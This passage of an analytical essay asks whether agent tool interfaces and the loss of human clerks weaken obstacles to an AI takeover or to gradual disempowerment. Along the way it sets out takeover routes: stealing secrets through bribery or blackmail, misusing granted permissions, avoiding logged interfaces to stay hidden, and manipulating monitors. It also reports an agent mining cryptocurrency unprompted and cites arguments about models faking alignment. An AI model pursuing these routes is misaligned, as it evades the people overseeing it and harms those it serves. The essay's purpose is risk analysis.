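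The argument about recording is weaker than it looks, because people miss things too. A bank that hadn't recorded the handshake could also start filming it. To match the manager, an agent only needs a record about as good as her memory. The Walkman argument is stronger, but it also applies to people, since Sony's managers didn't know whether the Walkman would sell. An AI system could launch a product and see what happened, as they did, although it would need money and time, as Ball says of experiments in general.

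Agents have at least three ways to pick up know-how that nobody has written for them. They can learn from records, such as a year of bookings and the delays that followed. They can learn by trial, such as moving a large party to a later time and seeing whether the kitchen copes. They can also learn from what users tell them. A diner who asks for "somewhere quiet, because my father is going deaf" gives them a fact that no restaurant's schema contains, and such details might help with the vague requests that gave shopping agents trouble. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to save its successful methods and common mistakes in a skill file as it works, for use next time.

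Some evidence suggests that agents can't write useful instructions for themselves. When Li and colleagues had three agents write skill files and then use them, the agents did 8 to 12 points worse than with no files. Some never found the files they had written, and others followed wrong advice that the files stated confidently. But the agents wrote these files before they attempted the tasks, so the result shows only that a model gains little by writing down what it already believes. The experiment did not test how much agents could improve by recording what they learned from failed attempts.

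### If whatever can be measured becomes cheap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a theoretical model in which the remainder keeps shrinking. They argue that the important question about a task is no longer whether it is routine but whether somebody can measure it. In simplified notation, the cost of automating a task is:

cost = H / (K × (A + P))

The cost of having an agent do a task depends on how much someone would have to measure to do it well, and on computing power, public knowledge and private records. An agent takes over the task when this cost falls below a person's wage.

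Suppose planning the restaurant's tables has H = 1,200, K = 10, A = 3 and P = 1, in arbitrary units. The agent's cost is 1,200 / (10 × 4) = 30, so a host whose wage is 20 keeps the job. Then the restaurant records a year of seating decisions and their results, and P rises to 5. The agent's cost falls to 1,200 / (10 × 8) = 15, and the agent replaces the host. Doubling the computing power would have had the same effect without any new records.

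The formula shows how recording and computing power can substitute for each other, but it can't settle the dispute because it assumes that they can. Under it, enough of either will push the cost below any wage, however large H is. Cosmos Institute would say that more records don't help with some tasks, and the formula has no term for such tasks.

The model also includes the cost of checking an agent's work. This cost rises with the time it takes for the result to become clear, and usually falls with the checker's experience. Together the two costs divide work into four zones, which might look like this in the restaurant:

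| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": confirming bookings | "Runaway Risk Zone": choosing which guests to turn away, since offended regulars may take months to disappear |
| Expensive to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": seasoning a sauce, which one taste can check | "Pure Tacit Zone": building the restaurant's reputation over many years |

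Catalini and colleagues expect agents' ability to do tasks to grow faster than people's ability to check the results. They also expect experts to speed this up by turning their own experience into training data, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". The chef who writes down the 20-minute rule, for example, becomes easier to replace. Meanwhile, fewer beginners do the routine work that would make them experts. People could therefore lose know-how before agents have acquired it, and no one at the restaurant would notice until the oven failed and neither the staff nor the agents knew what to do.

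People may keep producing new unwritten know-how as agents absorb the old. Horning extends Scott's argument to suggest that people will develop local knowledge around AI systems to make them seem to work. If the restaurant's agent kept moving a favourite customer to a worse table, for example, the host might learn that entering a false allergy note made it stop. The agent's records would then be wrong in a way that only the host understood.

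How fast agents catch up probably depends on how often they find out whether they were right. An agent that seats guests at a restaurant could learn within weeks how long a party of six stays, because it sees several such parties every night. It would learn much more slowly how to keep the regulars when a popular chef leaves, because that might happen once in ten years. Records from thousands of other restaurants would help, if their owners agreed to share them.

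## Does the rebuilding do the work a takeover would need?

An agent can book a table without knowing how to cook, and order chips without knowing how to make them. An AI system that tried to take control of the world would have to do far more than place orders, but it might do some of the work through interfaces that people had already built. The argument that the rebuilding would help such a system has four premises:

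1. A takeover would require an AI system to act through companies, machines and governments whose workings are dispersed among many people and partly tacit.
2. Agent interfaces remove much of the difficulty of acting through them.
3. People build these interfaces without anyone forcing them to.
4. A misaligned AI could use the interfaces for its own ends.

Different writers defend different premises, and most of them don't discuss tool protocols. Combining the premises into one argument and applying it to protocols like MCP is an inference from their work.

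### How much knowledge a takeover needs

Like Ball, Understanding AI's 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that scattered knowledge would stop a takeover. It traces the opposite view to chess, where a program has perfect information and fixed rules, so more computing power makes it stronger. But designing a rocket takes knowledge that rocket companies hold in private databases and in their engineers' heads. The essay predicts that each industry will have its own best AI, and that armies and weapons makers won't share what they know with a rogue system trying to build robots. It adds that people won't carry out years of trial and error for an AI unless they understand the task and the reason for it.

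Critics of Ball reply that this standard is too high, because an AI would only have to do better than the people opposing it. One reader of Ball's essay points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over through ordinary politics, industrial construction and biological weapons. Past coups offer some support for the critics' view. Officers were able to seize governments without knowing how to run a power station because the station's staff kept working.

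But the same reader accepts that a takeover seems unlikely if AI systems can't do all the work an economy needs, since they couldn't support themselves afterwards. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, takes a similar view of extinction in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). Vermeer's team examined how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or greenhouse gases to kill everyone, and concluded that it would have to do four things: adopt the goal; gain control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants; persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing; and keep going without human support.

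Causing human extinction would require more of an AI system than taking over, because a system that kept people working for it could rely on their tacit knowledge and would not have to replace them. That knowledge therefore protects people better against extinction than against takeover.

Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* uses chaos theory to give Ball's point about complex systems a firmer basis. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, which makes prediction difficult. Weather forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and no amount of intelligence could extend reliable forecasts indefinitely. If human behaviour is partly chaotic too, people would be harder for an AI to manipulate.

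Commenters replied that people manage chaotic systems by steering them. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path for long but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Another commenter added that steering works only while the player can keep intervening. Agent interfaces might help agents keep intervening, although the discussion did not mention them. An agent that can check a shop's stock every minute can correct a bad guess quickly, so it needs less foresight.

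### Which of Ball's obstacles the interfaces touch

Ball lists four obstacles to a takeover, and the rebuilding affects each of them differently.

| Obstacle | What agent interfaces change | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | An agent with money can spend it faster and in more places | Somebody still has to earn, give or steal the money |
| Complex systems | Agents get fresh readings and can correct mistakes sooner | Experiments that take years still take years |
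| Hidden knowledge | Agents can read the records that owners open to them | Trade secrets and unwritten skill |
| Human oversight | Work can go through without anyone looking at a screen | Permissions, logs and approval steps, where someone has set them up |

The shops, calendars and customer records that companies have opened to agents are also very different from chip plants, power grids and weapons. Most of the tools built so far are for programming.

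Two economists make a broader case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a company with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. While only the managers know what their neighbourhoods like, the chain does better if they also control the cafés. Once AI turns that knowledge into data, it can travel to headquarters, and central control may pay better. In the model, central control is sure to produce more if

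λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. α is the share of the return on extra effort that a manager could get without headquarters. λ is how many times more the effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés. With 11 cafés and α = 0.5, λ must be above 8.8 if headquarters can follow only two cafés, but only above 1.6 if AI lets it follow all 11.

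Something like this happened long before language models. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers began deciding what each store would stock. But both companies already had authority over their shops. The model explains why an owner might move decisions to the centre, which is different from an outsider seizing them.

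Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage in rare cases and in reading faces and voices, at least for a time. Laws may also keep a judge or a pilot in charge. Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* raises a more basic objection, that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. A café chain's headquarters has unwritten skill in marketing and supply, while much of what its cafés do is already in a manual. If AI supplied that skill, a café owner might manage without the chain.

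If Goldfarb is right, capable AI would spread power among many people, so more people could resist a system that tried to take over. Goldfarb warns that it would also spread the means to launch cyberattacks and build advanced weapons. Neither economics paper is about misaligned AI. The protection would also be weaker if the café owners all relied on the same few models.

### Secrets that no interface offers

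Replying to Ball in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, Alon (2026) argues that a superintelligent system could get hidden knowledge without the owner's permission. It could break into computers, trick employees with faked calls, bribe or blackmail them, or set up front companies among a firm's suppliers. It could also piece secrets together from patents, job adverts and satellite pictures. People already do these things. The Soviet Union had at least eight spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By Alon's account, nine engineers at TSMC, the chip maker in Ball's example, took more than 1,000 photographs of confidential process diagrams in 2025.

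Other people give information away. Alon cites a 2026 survey in which 48 percent of employees admitted to putting sensitive company or customer information into AI chatbots. Within three weeks of getting permission to use ChatGPT, staff in Samsung's chip division leaked source code and meeting notes to it, and Samsung then restricted its use.

The best answer to Alon is that stolen documents don't contain the know-how. Soviet scientists had detailed intelligence about the American bomb and a state programme to use it, but didn't test their own until 1949, four years after the Americans. A rival with a thousand photographs of process diagrams would likewise lack the skills that TSMC's employees hold collectively. Alon concedes that this part of Ball's argument has "genuine merit". An AI could pay or threaten the engineers instead, but it would then depend on them.

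Alon has a similar reply about capital. An experimental agent called ROME began mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to, and another, Truth Terminal, accumulated more than a million dollars in holdings by promoting a digital token. These cases show that AI systems can acquire some money, but a leading chip plant costs tens of billions of dollars, so the cases don't show that an AI could buy its way past Ball's obstacle.

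None of Alon's methods requires an agent interface, so if Alon is right, hidden knowledge was already a weak obstacle before the rebuilding began. The leaks to chatbots are the most closely connected to the rebuilding. An employee who once pasted a single document into a chatbot can now connect an assistant to the company's whole file store. This probably exposes much more, but a misaligned model would still need a way to combine what its copies had read in thousands of separate sessions.

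### The clerk who would have noticed

The rebuilding has a more direct effect on human oversight. Suppose someone asks a company to send a supplier's payments to a new bank account. A clerk who opens the supplier's record may notice that its phone number also changed last week, and call the old number to check. If an agent makes the change by calling a tool, the company's server may check only that the agent has permission and that the account number has the right format. The company can add an approval step, but someone has to think of it in advance, whereas a clerk can become suspicious without anyone having planned for it.

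Many weak checks can add up to a strong one. If a plan needed 100 such requests, each handled by a different clerk with a 3 percent chance of catching it, all 100 would get through about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If agents replaced 80 of the clerks and nothing else checked those requests, the figure would rise to 54 percent (0.97²⁰). Software could take over the checking and might be better at it, since it can read every line of a log. But 80 copies of one program may all miss the same thing, which is less likely with 80 clerks who notice different things.

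*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the same kind of safeguard in government. Officials use their judgement when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. If AI systems did this work, refusal would become less likely, even though nobody had voted to remove the safeguard.

Alon doubts that human checks would work in any case, because people would have to know they were dealing with a superintelligent system, resist its deceptions and coordinate with one another. Alon compares relying on such checks to expecting a prison to hold someone more capable than all its guards and designers together.

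However, a clerk can obstruct a plan without realizing that anything is wrong. A request may wait because a form is missing or because the manager who signs it is on holiday. Such delays give other people time to notice the plan, but only if companies still employ clerks and managers. If Ball is right about oversight, the rebuilding gradually removes a real obstacle to a takeover. It matters less if Alon is right, because the obstacle would have failed anyway.

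### Whether a misaligned AI could use what people volunteer

Software and website owners build most agent interfaces voluntarily, so an AI system would not have to impose legibility the way the rulers Scott describes did. Its opponents would therefore have no such campaign to notice.

Scott also describes many schemes to make society legible that failed because they left out things that mattered. An AI that tried to run companies through their tool descriptions might ruin them in the same way. But a scheme can fail to improve people's lives and still succeed at controlling them. In Scott's account, Soviet collective farms were bad at growing food but made it much easier for the state to take the grain.

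A misaligned AI would also need a reason to seek power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises several arguments that it would have one. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that current training methods could produce a model that fakes good behaviour to win people's trust, and later seizes power to set its own rewards. Joe Carlsmith argues that highly capable, autonomous systems might seek power because power would help them achieve other goals.

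Ball is more hopeful about motives. He expects markets to reward alignment, because customers will want assistants whose judgement they can trust. Alon replies that markets reward whatever a company can demonstrate, such as a refusal to help make weapons. No one can yet demonstrate that a model shares its users' values and isn't just behaving well while people watch.

If a widely used assistant were misaligned, it would start with all the permissions its users had given it, so it wouldn't need to break in. Service owners could still limit those permissions and check their logs, so an AI trying to stay hidden might avoid the new interfaces and use the ordinary pages, which leave a less useful record.

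A misaligned assistant might still do a lot of harm within its permissions if no approval step stopped it. For that harm to become a takeover, many copies would have to pursue one plan across services whose owners could each cut them off. None of the arguments about motive shows how the copies would coordinate this way.

### Whether an AI could manage without the new interfaces

An AI capable of outmanoeuvring the world's governments could surely use websites designed for people, so it wouldn't need interfaces built for agents. The strongest models already succeed about as often through a well-designed graphical interface as through an API. Agent interfaces would decide the outcome only for a system that was otherwise capable of taking over but bad at using screens, and such a system becomes less likely as agents improve at using them.

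A large group of weak agents might be an exception. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, might emerge from agents that each lack it. To write a financial report, one agent could find a company's filings, a second extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigned the work and wrote the summary. The paper calls MCP and a similar protocol for messages between agents "a critical enabler" of this "patchwork AGI". Tool interfaces also help small models most. But a group that can write a report together doesn't necessarily share a goal, and a takeover without a shared goal is hard to imagine.

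The counterfactual shows only that agent interfaces add little to what a single strong system could do. They may still increase how much it does before somebody stops it. Shopping agents used 3.4 times as many tokens on ordinary pages as with NLWeb, and Reflex's ratio was about 45. If those ratios held elsewhere, a system running on a small amount of stolen computing power could do roughly 3 to 45 times as many tasks through agent interfaces. The saving would matter much less to a system that controlled a data centre.

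Human dependence on AI may matter more than speed or cost. Businesses would presumably give agents less work without cheap interfaces. Tomašev and colleagues argue that standards that make connecting agents almost effortless could lead to "hyper-adoption" that outpaces safety measures. The interfaces might therefore have their largest effect years before any takeover attempt, by influencing how much of the world's work AI systems do by then.

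Ball raises a related worry. He imagines a future model, Claude 10, so embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that people can hardly picture life without it. Anthropic then trains Claude 11 on data that shows this dependence. Ball says nobody knows how much harder alignment would be in such a world.

Critics cite this passage to argue against Ball. They say an AI that ran the armed forces and biological laboratories and did most jobs would already be past the obstacles he describes, because people would have given it those roles. They compare today's AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should consider what it will be able to do in a year.

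Ball's best answer would be that this future assumes AI can acquire the know-how to do nearly every job, which he disputes. That future would also probably contain many AI systems with different owners, and some could monitor others. The critics respond that misaligned systems might cooperate, or that one might manipulate the system monitoring it. No evidence yet settles how likely either is. But Ball's obstacles make it hard for an AI system to get in, so they offer much less protection against one that people have already let in.

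### Losing control when no AI has a plan

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labour. A café provides coffee because customers can pay for it, and most can pay because somebody needs their work.

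On this account, control could slip away as follows:

1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more and more jobs. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so ordinary people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' work. Like states that live on oil money, they have less need to please their citizens.
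4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

People might stay rich for a long time while their influence fell. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to meet their basic needs.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, stresses that the AI systems in this account need not be misaligned, disobey, revolt or collude. "Gradual" could also mean only a few years. Mowshowitz thinks the argument also needs the assumption that people will increasingly let AI systems act without an owner's direct control, because those who do will outcompete the rest.

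The rebuilding fits this account better than it fits a secret plot. Owners grant the access themselves, so an AI doesn't need to steal secrets. Tacit knowledge is also less of a barrier, because skilled people can stay in each job until an agent is good enough to replace them. A teapot shop adds tools for agents under the same kind of pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect will make companies reduce human oversight.

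Their argument concerns AI labour in general and doesn't depend on tool protocols. Tomašev and colleagues partly connect the two by arguing that easier integration speeds up the replacement of human labour by agents. One can infer from the two papers that agent interfaces hasten a loss of human control, but this inference depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly all work, which the interfaces can't bring about by themselves.

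Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička points out that people interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse it. The paper borrows a historian's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Apple's opposition to WebMCP and Amazon's lawsuit are small examples of resistance, though both companies had commercial motives.

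Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop the process even if they noticed it, because each attempted remedy creates a new weakness. For example, people who lose their jobs and receive state support come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why it would fail everywhere, so the gradual account is more convincing as a description of a pressure than as a forecast. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe, and expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe conflict.

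Losing control for a while is also different from losing it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. A shop that lets agents take its orders but can switch its tools off has only delegated a task, and even a company that has dismissed its clerks can hire new ones.

### How a sudden takeover could come to depend on gradual changes

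*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the work of Kulveit and colleagues with three routes to disempowerment described by Bales in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. A sudden takeover would most resemble domination, while the gradual account is closer to disenfranchisement. The rebuilding plays a different part in each:

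| | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI need a plan? | Yes | No |
| How do AI systems get access? | By misusing permissions or getting round them | Owners grant it to save money or keep customers |
| Which interfaces matter? | Whatever exists that day, including screens | Those that make it cheaper to do without staff |
| What could stop it? | People notice in time and can still act | Voters, owners and workers refuse changes or reverse them |
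| What does the rebuilding add? | Speed and scale | A lower cost for each step |

A tool for selling goods online would hardly help an AI carry out a sudden takeover. The rebuilding would matter much more if it reached machines that act in the physical world. RAND warns of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, though it adds that existing security practices could reduce the risk if properly applied. The danger would also be greater if one model held broad, lasting permissions at many companies, because a single fault in its aims could affect them all at once.

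The slow changes could also leave people less able to respond to a sudden one. Suppose a hospital suspects that the agents managing its drug orders are acting strangely. If its staff can still place the orders by hand, it can shut the agents off that afternoon and investigate. If it let go of the staff who could do this years ago, it has to weigh its suspicion against the risk that patients won't get their medicine that night, and it may leave the agents running.
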